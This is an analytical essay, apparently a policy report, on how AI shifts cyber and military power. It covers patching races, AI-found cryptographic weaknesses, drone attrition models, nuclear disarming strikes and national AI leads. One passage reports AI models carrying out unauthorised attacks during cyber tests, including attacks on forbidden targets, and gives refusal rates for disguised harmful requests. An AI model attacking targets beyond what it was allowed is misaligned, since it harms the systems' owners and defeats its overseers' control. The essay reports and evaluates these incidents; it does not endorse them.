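More people may also become capable of attacking. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. They expected AI to make sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more attackers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Suppose 200 groups each make 50 serious attempts a year and succeed in 10 percent of them, causing 1,000 break-ins a year. If a model brings 2,000 other groups up to the same standard, the total rises to 11,000, although no attack is more sophisticated than before. OpenAI's High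 level describes this danger.

Developers try to limit misuse by restricting access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters that can block a request or ban an account. But restrictions mostly just delay access, since the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests.

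Models may also act as attackers themselves. In an incident at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack during a cyber test. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents of this kind. OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol attacked forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out one type of unauthorised attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's result deserves more weight, because a developer may train a model to avoid repeating a known incident without preventing other kinds.

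### The race to patch

When a software maker publishes a patch for a flaw, it also tells attackers that older versions have that flaw. The risk then depends on how quickly attackers can write an exploit and how quickly users install the patch.

Suppose a flaw affects *N* servers and their owners patch half of the remaining ones every *h* days. Attackers have a working exploit after *E* days. From then on, if nobody were patching, they would break into half of the remaining servers every *k* days. The two sides are now competing for the same machines, and attackers get a share of *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*). The total number they break into is:

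*N* × 2^(−*E*/*h*) × *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*)

The table uses a million servers and a *k* of five days.

| Time to patch half the servers | Time to write an exploit | Still unpatched when attacks begin | Broken into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 125,000 | 83,000 |
| 10 days | 1 day | 933,000 | 622,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 500,000 | 83,000 |
| 8 hours | 1 day | 125,000 | 7,800 |

If AI cuts the time to write an exploit from 30 days to one and nothing else changes, the damage rises more than sevenfold. Faster patching reduces the damage because fewer servers are open when the attacks begin and owners patch the rest sooner. In this example, patching ten times faster makes up for exploits that arrive thirty times faster. But attackers can also run more copies of the AI. If this let them break into half of the remaining servers every 12 hours instead of every five days, the figure in the third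 row would rise from 83,000 to about 333,000.

A government could use this formula to set a threshold by choosing the largest number of break-ins it would tolerate and calculating how short *E* can become before break-ins exceed that number. It would have to treat some machines separately, because nobody will ever patch certain old routers, and a hospital may need weeks to check that a patch doesn't disable a scanner.

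Defenders have a better chance if they search before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its maker uses a model to find and fix 80 of them before release. If attackers use a different model that also finds 80 percent of flaws, independently of the first, they will find 16 of the remaining 20. If they use the same model in the same way, they may find almost none, because it will miss the same flaws. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a team of AI researchers can achieve but here favours whoever searches first. AISI has used frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform, and reports that they found a configuration error that let intruders impersonate other users.

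### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites were patched. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

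By 26 October, the only confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

An optimist can fairly count this as a success for defence. AI helped well-meaning researchers find two dangerous flaws, and the repairs arrived before any known wave of attacks. A more alarmed reader would point out that working attacks appeared within five days. If site owners patched half of the remaining servers every ten days, 71 percent would still have been vulnerable by then. Large organisations had to restrict their own services to stay safe, which is a harm even if no attacker gets in. The lack of reported mass attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, since spies who break into a server try not to be noticed. The episode shows that defenders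 can get ahead of attackers when they find the flaw first and treat it as an emergency, but not that they could do so every week.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced more serious findings from unreleased models.

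| Finding | What the researchers weakened | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| July, HAWK | A proposed method for digital signatures | Systems in use |
| July, AES | A cut-down version of the most widely used cipher of its type | AES as people actually use it |
| December, algorithms not named | Some of the cryptography that now protects the internet | The newer US post-quantum standards |

The July results in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) look like a gain for defence. HAWK was a candidate "post-quantum" algorithm, designed to withstand quantum computers, and it is much better to find a weakness before an algorithm is adopted than after. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this work, because the world is already choosing replacements for its older algorithms.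 His argument holds only if AI doesn't break the replacements too.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying cryptographic algorithms already in use (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, connects the findings to a warning the US National Security Agency issued three days earlier, and reports that the companies will not publish their methods. The Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance.

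Outsiders can't check a result when they don't know which algorithm it concerns. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. A subtler result, which makes an attack faster but still impractical, may need human experts to verify it even when a computer has checked the proof. The December findings have some outside support. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, considered the discovery new and valid.

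Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes much longer than patching a program, because many products use the algorithm and have to keep working together. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years switching to post-quantum standards, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Few banks or governments have as many engineers and AI agents to assign to the work. Switching also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. If the weaknesses affect encryption rather than signatures, and someone turns them into a practical attack, the spy could still read those messages.

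Defenders have a head start, since the discoverers warned the government and sound replacements already exist. That lead will last until someone less careful makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although not necessarily the same ones, so keeping the methods secret may not delay others for long. A rival whose models are about a year behind could reach this point around the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have replaced their vulnerable cryptography by then, but an organisation on a timetable of several years would not.

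## Estimating effects on military power

Outside cyber operations, most military power depends on equipment and trained people, so expert thinking takes longer to increase it. If a million copies of an AI system designed an excellent drone today, an army would still have to test it, find a factory to build it and train soldiers to fly it. The army would also need new doctrine, or agreed methods for using the drone, so that commanders know when to use it and other units know what to expect from it.

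Wars also use up equipment quickly. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles during its 39-day war with the United States in early 2026. To launch drones at that rate for a year, a country would need about 41,000 of them. A better design might halve that number, but that would still leave about 20,000 to build.

AI can improve the use of existing weapons much sooner. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military used AI in the same war to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. It hit more than 13,000 targets, or about 330 a day. That total doesn't show how much AI contributed, because faster planning would have achieved little without the aircraft, bombs and crews the United States already had.

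*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, offers a way to organise such estimates. It divides warfare into competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and cyber defence. Its assessment is explicitly preliminary, with confidence varying across the four.

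### Quantity against quality

The United States has long preferred a small number of excellent, expensive weapons, such as the F-35 fighter, which costs about $80 million. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND report, explains why AI might favour large numbers of weapons instead. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat, life support or pilot with years of training, and an air force can store it like a missile and test it occasionally.

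RAND bases its comparison on the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. The model assumes that every aircraft can fire at any aircraft on the other side. If the two sides have *A* and *B* aircraft, and each aircraft destroys enemies at a rate of *a* or *b*, their losses over time are:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the winner is the side with the larger product of effectiveness and the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

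Suppose one side has 100 aircraft, each 25 times as effective as the other side's. Its strength is 25 × 100², or 250,000. The other side can match that with 500 cheaper aircraft, since 500² is also 250,000. With 600, it would win and have about 330 left. Being 25 times as effective therefore makes up for being outnumbered by only five to one.

RAND's historical example is the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which had a quality advantage of roughly nine to one over the American P-51D. Three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to cancel it. RAND thinks nine to one is probably about as large a quality advantage as anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. It also estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. A robotic fleet three times the size of a J-20 fleet would therefore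 cost 64 percent as much. The J-20 would have to be more than 22 times as effective as the robotic fighter to be the better buy.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the aircraft can fight at once. If only a few can reach the battle at a time, perhaps because the cheap ones have a short range, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The 100 excellent aircraft would then match 2,500 cheaper ones instead of 500. The Dupuy Institute reports that the military historian Trevor Dupuy doubted models that build up whole campaigns from Lanchester equations, because he thought they couldn't capture friction, the confusion and accidents that disrupt real operations.

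The Iran war offers some support for RAND. The United States dominated the air, but Iran destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and hit several radars. This shows that cheap weapons can hurt a superior force, but not that they can defeat it in the air. RAND claims only that AI could make the larger force the cheaper one, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Either side could gain the advantage. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) suggests that cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power with more numerous forces.

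### Hiding against finding

Better sensors and faster analysis seem to favour the side that is searching. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril, who expects hiding to become much harder, "if not impossible", as the world turns into "one giant sensor".

RAND expects the fog of war to persist and thinks it might get thicker, because AI can also organise deception. The "fog of war machine" RAND describes would direct large numbers of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real units when no satellite is overhead. Suppose an army hides 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys. The enemy's AI recognises 95 percent of the real launchers but mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for real ones. It reports 185 targets, 90 of them fake, and misses five launchers. If the army adds another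 900 decoys, the enemy has to attack 275 targets and still misses five launchers.

RAND also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that known methods for finding the exact answer can take impossibly long on large cases. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a commander usually needs a good answer rather than a perfect one, and most battlefields may not resemble the hardest cases, although a clever opponent would try to create them. RAND makes a simpler and stronger point that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

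Recent experience also supports RAND's view. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) describes how Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and destroyed a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft in Operation Spiderweb. The operation shows that deception still works, but one success is poor evidence that it will become easier. The balance may also differ between targets, since an army can build a decoy truck much more cheaply than a decoy aircraft carrier.

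### Centralised against decentralised command

RAND thinks armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. It doesn't expect an AI general to direct an entire war from one headquarters, or drone swarms to make all their own decisions, though either could happen in theory. Its reason is that different levels of command know different things. A company at the front may know that a bridge is damaged, while headquarters knows that a convoy needs to cross it tonight. Smarter planners at both levels don't help if the enemy is jamming the radio link between them.

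AI could reduce this difference in knowledge when data links work. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using it to condense reports on their way up the chain of command and turn the results into short guidance for front-line units. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that such systems change who does the thinking as well as speeding up decisions. RAND's conclusion is therefore most convincing for armies that expect heavy jamming. Missile defence could become much more centralised because it has reliable data links and very short deadlines.

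### Cyber offence against cyber defence

RAND is cautiously optimistic about cyber defence. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one flaw, but AI could reduce the attacker's advantage by writing code with far fewer flaws.

Armies would benefit slowly, because they keep software for decades. Suppose AI-written code has a tenth as many flaws as older code, and an army replaces a tenth of its remaining old code each year. After five years, its software would have only 37 percent fewer flaws. AI could also repair the old code, but engineers would still have to test each repair before putting it into an aircraft or a missile, while attackers can use their own AI at once. RAND also warns that the defenders' AI becomes a target, since an intruder who controls it may also control the network it guards.

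*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a broad review of the research, reaches no conclusion about which side AI would favour. The 2026 evidence on peacetime attacks is still mixed, so RAND's finding describes a plausible long-term outcome that an army shouldn't count on in its next war.

### Planning depth

Military advantages don't always grow smoothly with better AI. Pruet and colleagues define planning depth as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out. Some situations contain a trap, a move that looks attractive until a planner looks far enough ahead. In these situations, a small increase in planning depth can produce a sudden advantage.

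Suppose a general is considering moving fuel depots closer to the front. For five moves, the army advances faster. On the sixth, the enemy destroys the only bridge behind the depots and the army runs out of fuel. A planner that looks two moves ahead and one that looks five moves ahead both recommend the plan. A planner that looks six moves ahead rejects it, and can also set the same trap for an opponent.

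If every decision has ten options, looking five moves ahead means checking 100,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means checking a million. An army that can check only 100,000 sequences could increase its computing power fivefold and still fall into a trap six moves ahead. If it then doubled its computing power, it would avoid the trap. Its rivals would see its computing power grow steadily but no change in its results until that doubling.

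Pruet and colleagues add that deception becomes more tempting when one side thinks the other can't see as far ahead. If a trap gains ten units when it works and loses one when the opponent declines it, setting it is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 9 percent. AI could make such traps easy enough for many commanders to use, even if none of them intends to escalate the conflict.

War is less predictable than this example. A planner that predicts each move correctly 90 percent of the time foresees all six only 53 percent of the time, so better intelligence may extend how far ahead it can plan more than extra computing power would. A general who keeps spare fuel and a second route can also survive traps that nobody on the staff has noticed. The weaker planner may then avoid sudden defeat but have to spend heavily on precautions.

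Planning depth, at least, can be tested. War-game designers could build exercises with traps at known depths, from two moves to perhaps ten, and give them to AI systems and experienced staffs. It would be a useful warning if an AI system regularly avoided traps the staffs missed, including in exercises with hidden information and an opponent who adapts.

### What a disarming strike would require

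Advantages in conventional war matter less against a country with a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. An attacker might remove that capability by destroying all the weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry the launch order, or shooting down the missiles in flight. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed these methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025. They doubted that AI would soon make any of them reliable enough to try.

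By contrast, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment to a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several huge projects at once, each aimed at a different part of its rival's arsenal.

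**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining sonar, magnetic measurements and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface. Pimpale suggests adding satellites with lasers, which might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. But he accepts that satellites would detect them only intermittently, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow them.

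Winter-Levy replies that this would take an enormous number of drones, and that most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The defender can also sabotage sensors or play recordings of a submarine as a decoy. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But the US Navy set a worrying precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

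**Mobile launchers**, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles, are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures of China's launchers in parades could be used to train a model. But the attacker also has to hit a launcher before it drives away. The table shows how many warheads an attacker would need to destroy one launcher if each warhead destroys everything within five kilometres and the launcher can drive in any direction.

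| Time from last sighting to impact | Launcher at 60 km/h | Launcher at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 36 warheads | 81 warheads |
| 10 minutes | 4 warheads | 9 warheads |
| 5 minutes | 1 warhead | 2 to 3 warheads |

AI can reduce the time needed to find mobile launchers, but it can't shorten the flight of the missile sent to destroy them. A land-based missile takes up to about 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, but the submarines would need to be near the coast, and launchers farther inland would be out of range. The defender also has cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks.

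**Silos** have known positions, but an attacker has to hit each one almost directly before its missile leaves, and Pimpale notes that silos react faster than any other launch system. AI would therefore have to help build more precise missiles and delay the defender's warning. A worried defender can respond by launching as soon as its sensors report an attack, which protects the missiles but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

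**Command links** look more vulnerable to AI than the rest of a nuclear force. The American network alone has more than 150 systems, and an intruder might disable early warning or disrupt orders. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be more likely to buy time for other attacks than to prevent retaliation on its own. The attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking a war, so it would have to rely on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, so they could retaliate even if London couldn't send an order.

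Later events have weakened this part of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case the most. Since their interview, AI systems have become much better at finding unknown software flaws and writing exploits. Old estimates of the security of nuclear command networks therefore need checking, although these networks are isolated and heavily guarded, and this progress doesn't prove that anyone could break into one.

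**Missile defence** has to identify real warheads among decoys and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help recognise decoys, but rivals would hide their decoys' characteristics or stage misleading tests. They could also deliver weapons by other means, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

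Pimpale again focuses on cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, but AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000. His own evidence supports a much smaller reduction. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. If it also halved all other costs, the total would fall by a factor of four to six. The interceptor would then cost at least $1.5 million, still more than the missile. Cheaper components and mass production could lower the price further, but a hundredfold reduction would require far more than automating research and administration.

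### How close to perfect the strike must be

The attacker has to succeed against all these weapons at nearly the same time. Suppose the defender has 800 warheads, and the attacker has the following chances of destroying each carrier, which are invented for this example.

| Force | Chance of destroying each carrier | Expected surviving warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 submarines with 100 warheads each | 95% | 20 |
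| 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each | 95% | 5 |
| 300 silos with one warhead each | 98% | 6 |

On average 31 warheads survive, and a missile defence that stops 80 percent of them lets about six through. But many more would get through if a submarine escaped. If each submarine's chance of escaping is independent of the others, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one escapes with 100 warheads, of which about 20 would get through. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying everything, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 7,900 per target, and no rehearsal could show that it had achieved that.

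Whether the attacker needs to meet that standard is partly a political question. Winter-Levy describes a common view among academics that even a few surviving weapons would make victory meaningless. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. An AI system that raised the attacker's success rate from 80 to 95 percent would change little on the academic view, but on the damage-limitation view it could make a president's threats more credible.

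AI could therefore weaken deterrence well before anyone could carry out a perfect strike. A country that fears for its weapons may disperse them, let lower-ranking officers launch them or rely more on automated warning, all of which make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to be less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident they could retaliate.

The evidence favours Winter-Levy and Lalwani for the next few years, because Pimpale's plan needs large satellite networks, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. But their case depends on defenders keeping up, and they accept that AI could advance faster than a country can adapt. The riskiest advance would be better analysis of data from existing sensors, because a rival might not notice it in time to respond.

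### Adoption by armed forces

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior security experts, many of them former officials, who often described adopting AI as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is "wired shut". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought officials had enough information but suffered from a "visceral belief gap". Pruet and colleagues suggest that leaders need safe places to experiment with AI themselves.

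These interviews took place before the Iran war, which showed that the Pentagon can adopt some AI quickly. Planning software can fit into an existing headquarters, while a robotic air force needs new factories, careers and chains of command. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise expects organisation, culture and doctrine, as well as the technology, to shape AI's effect on the military balance.

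The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to try to remove some of these obstacles. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the US military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component.

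*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a timetable for the command. The services were to receive directions on careers in robotics by 4 December, and officials are to discuss purchasing powers with Congress by the end of the month. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't pass.

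That would be a year after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, which is quick for a large military reform. But if AI time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the first training courses may teach soldiers to supervise systems that are already out of date. The command can also start operating before its force is complete, so the number of drones delivered and units trained would be better evidence of progress than the opening of a headquarters.

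Slow adoption matters most when rivals adopt faster. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, warns that American superiority could erode during a long war if opponents adapt and mass-produce equipment more quickly. It recommends judging weapons by their cost per effect, such as dollars per target destroyed. That measure would show a cheap drone's advantage over a more capable aircraft, if it also counted the drones that missed or never arrived.

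### Candidate thresholds and what observers could see

The thresholds below apply to effects on military power rather than to a model's general ability.

| Field | Candidate threshold | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic aircraft | A state can replace a year of wartime losses, and its aircraft are cheap enough to outweigh the rival's quality | Factories, orders and large exercises |
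| Planning | An AI system regularly avoids traps that expert staffs miss | Almost nothing, unless someone publishes the exercises |
| Submarines | A state can continuously track every rival submarine on patrol | Satellites and underwater drones, but not how well they work |
| Mobile launchers | A state can hit nearly all of them within ten minutes of a sighting | Missile tests and deployments, but not the tracking software |
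| Silos | A state can destroy nearly all of them before their missiles leave | Missile tests and deployments, but not the ability to delay a warning |
| Command links | A state can delay retaliation for longer than its attack takes | Probably nothing |
| Missile defence | Stopping another warhead and its decoys costs less than adding them | Tests, launches and budgets |
| Adoption | Ordinary units receive useful new software before rivals can counter it | Training and purchases, but not the software's quality |

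Threatening second-strike capability would require progress in most of the nuclear rows at once, though very good missile defence could make up for some failures elsewhere. Satellites, factories and interceptors take years to build, so rivals should have time to notice them. The dangerous exception is software that suddenly makes existing equipment more effective.

A government can look for that exception by testing its own forces. It could give its best AI system the kinds of satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals that a rival probably has, and ask it to find the government's own submarines and launchers. If the system found one launcher in ten this year and four in ten the next, the government would have reason to improve its decoys without waiting for proof that a rival could do the same. The government would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models,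 and with decoys the testers hadn't told the system about.

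## Judging whether a lead would be decisive

A state has a decisive advantage if its lead is large enough for it to impose its will on all rivals without unacceptable losses. To judge whether an AI lead would be decisive, an analyst has to estimate how long the lead will last, how fast the leader will progress in that time, and how soon it can turn better AI into usable power.

### The arithmetic of a lead

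Suppose a rival reaches every level of AI ability three months after the leader. The leader is then ahead by three months of progress at the ordinary pace, six months of ordinary progress if the pace has doubled, and thirty months if it is ten times as fast.

| Lead | Worth at the ordinary pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
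| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

The rival still waits only three months for each new ability if it speeds up in the same way once it reaches the same level. It might not do so, because the leader may have more chips or keep its best research models private. If the leader moves at twice the ordinary pace and the rival doesn't speed up at all, a gap worth three months of ordinary progress grows to fifteen months within a year. At ten times the ordinary pace, the gap grows to more than nine years.

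The leader also has to put its better AI to use. Its head start in the field is:

head start = lead in AI + rival's deployment time − leader's deployment time

The figures below are invented.

| Use of AI | Lead in AI | Leader's deployment time | Rival's deployment time | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
| Finding software flaws, with a slow rival | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months | 8 months |
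| Building a drone fleet, with a rival that has more factories | 3 months | 36 months | 24 months | The rival is 9 months ahead |

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a government could deploy new AI abilities in hacking or drone coordination within weeks. That is plausible when the equipment already exists. The paper also accepts that China could make up for having slightly weaker models by adopting them faster, as happens in the last row.

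### How large the gaps are now

Outsiders can measure how far open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the best models on public sale, though they can't compare the best unreleased models of rival countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress and counting the days since a proprietary model first reached it.

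When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The gap grows by a day every day until the next big release, when it shrinks suddenly, so any estimate of it should state the date it applies to.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
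| Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, on the same date (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber tests, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

The gap differs on other tests. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that when the model launched in October, it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index, which Anthropic had released the month before. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The Epoch AI average of four months may therefore be too low if its index relies mostly on public tests.

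The gap in cyber skills looks larger than the overall gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. That puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months behind.

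Part of the cyber gap may be deliberate. Moonshot says it reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A state that wanted this ability could ask the company to leave it in.

A model well behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A six-month lead doesn't protect a defender who needs more than six months to prepare.

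None of these figures measures one state's lead over another. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights, so the company itself was about 52 days behind. American companies also hold models back, and Raschka warns that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company uses its best model internally for three months before selling it, and its Chinese rival sells each model as soon as it is ready, the public gap understates the American lead by three months.

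METR estimates that Anthropic's pace multiplier is about two. At that pace, a leader that is three to seven months ahead has a lead equal to six to fourteen months of ordinary AI progress.

### What shortens or lengthens a lead

Developers that are behind can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, and calls this "systematic industrial espionage". Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation.

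Moonshot attributes the strength of its earlier Kimi K3 model to its own architecture. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend on distillation, but K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot could have collected any outputs it used before the defences tightened. A rival can distil only models it can use, so a leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

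Theft could close a gap very quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American algorithms could soon be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power, and that China could easily steal them. If China stole a model's weights, it wouldn't even have to train the model itself.

A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If each country used all of its chips to run the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. It could also run many more experiments to develop the next model, so it might regain a lead that theft had erased.

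Chip controls work more slowly than theft, because they reduce a rival's future progress without taking away the models it already has. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that China's Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models on American chips in South-East Asia.

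The United States has since tried to close the second route. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for advanced chips. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If every release came out two months behind and no other company filled the interval between releases, a developer would be five months behind on average if it released every six months, and eight months behind if it released once a year.

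Published research shortens a lead by giving rivals results they didn't have to produce themselves. Aschenbrenner's example is Yi-34B, a Chinese model with essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, an American model whose design Meta had published. Even the news that a method works can help a rival, because the rival no longer has to use chips to find out.

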